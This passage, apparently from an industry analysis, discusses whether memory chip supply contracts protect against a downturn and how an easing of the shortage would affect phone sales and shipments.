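Contracts do not fully protect against a downturn, however. A cloud company with too much memory could press its supplier to delay deliveries, and a supplier with unsold chips would have little reason to refuse all of its largest customers' requests. ICT Business describes the decline in phone shipments as fundamentally a supply problem. If so, extra memory should help fairly soon after it reaches phone makers.

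IDC has stronger grounds for expecting phone sales to recover slowly than for expecting memory prices to stay high. Makers set their prices and product ranges months ahead, so cheaper memory would take time to affect phone prices, and many buyers will have replaced their phones by then. Gangwar reports that some industry sources expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030. If AI spending fell sharply, the shortage would probably end sooner than that, and well before phone shipments returned to their 2025 level.
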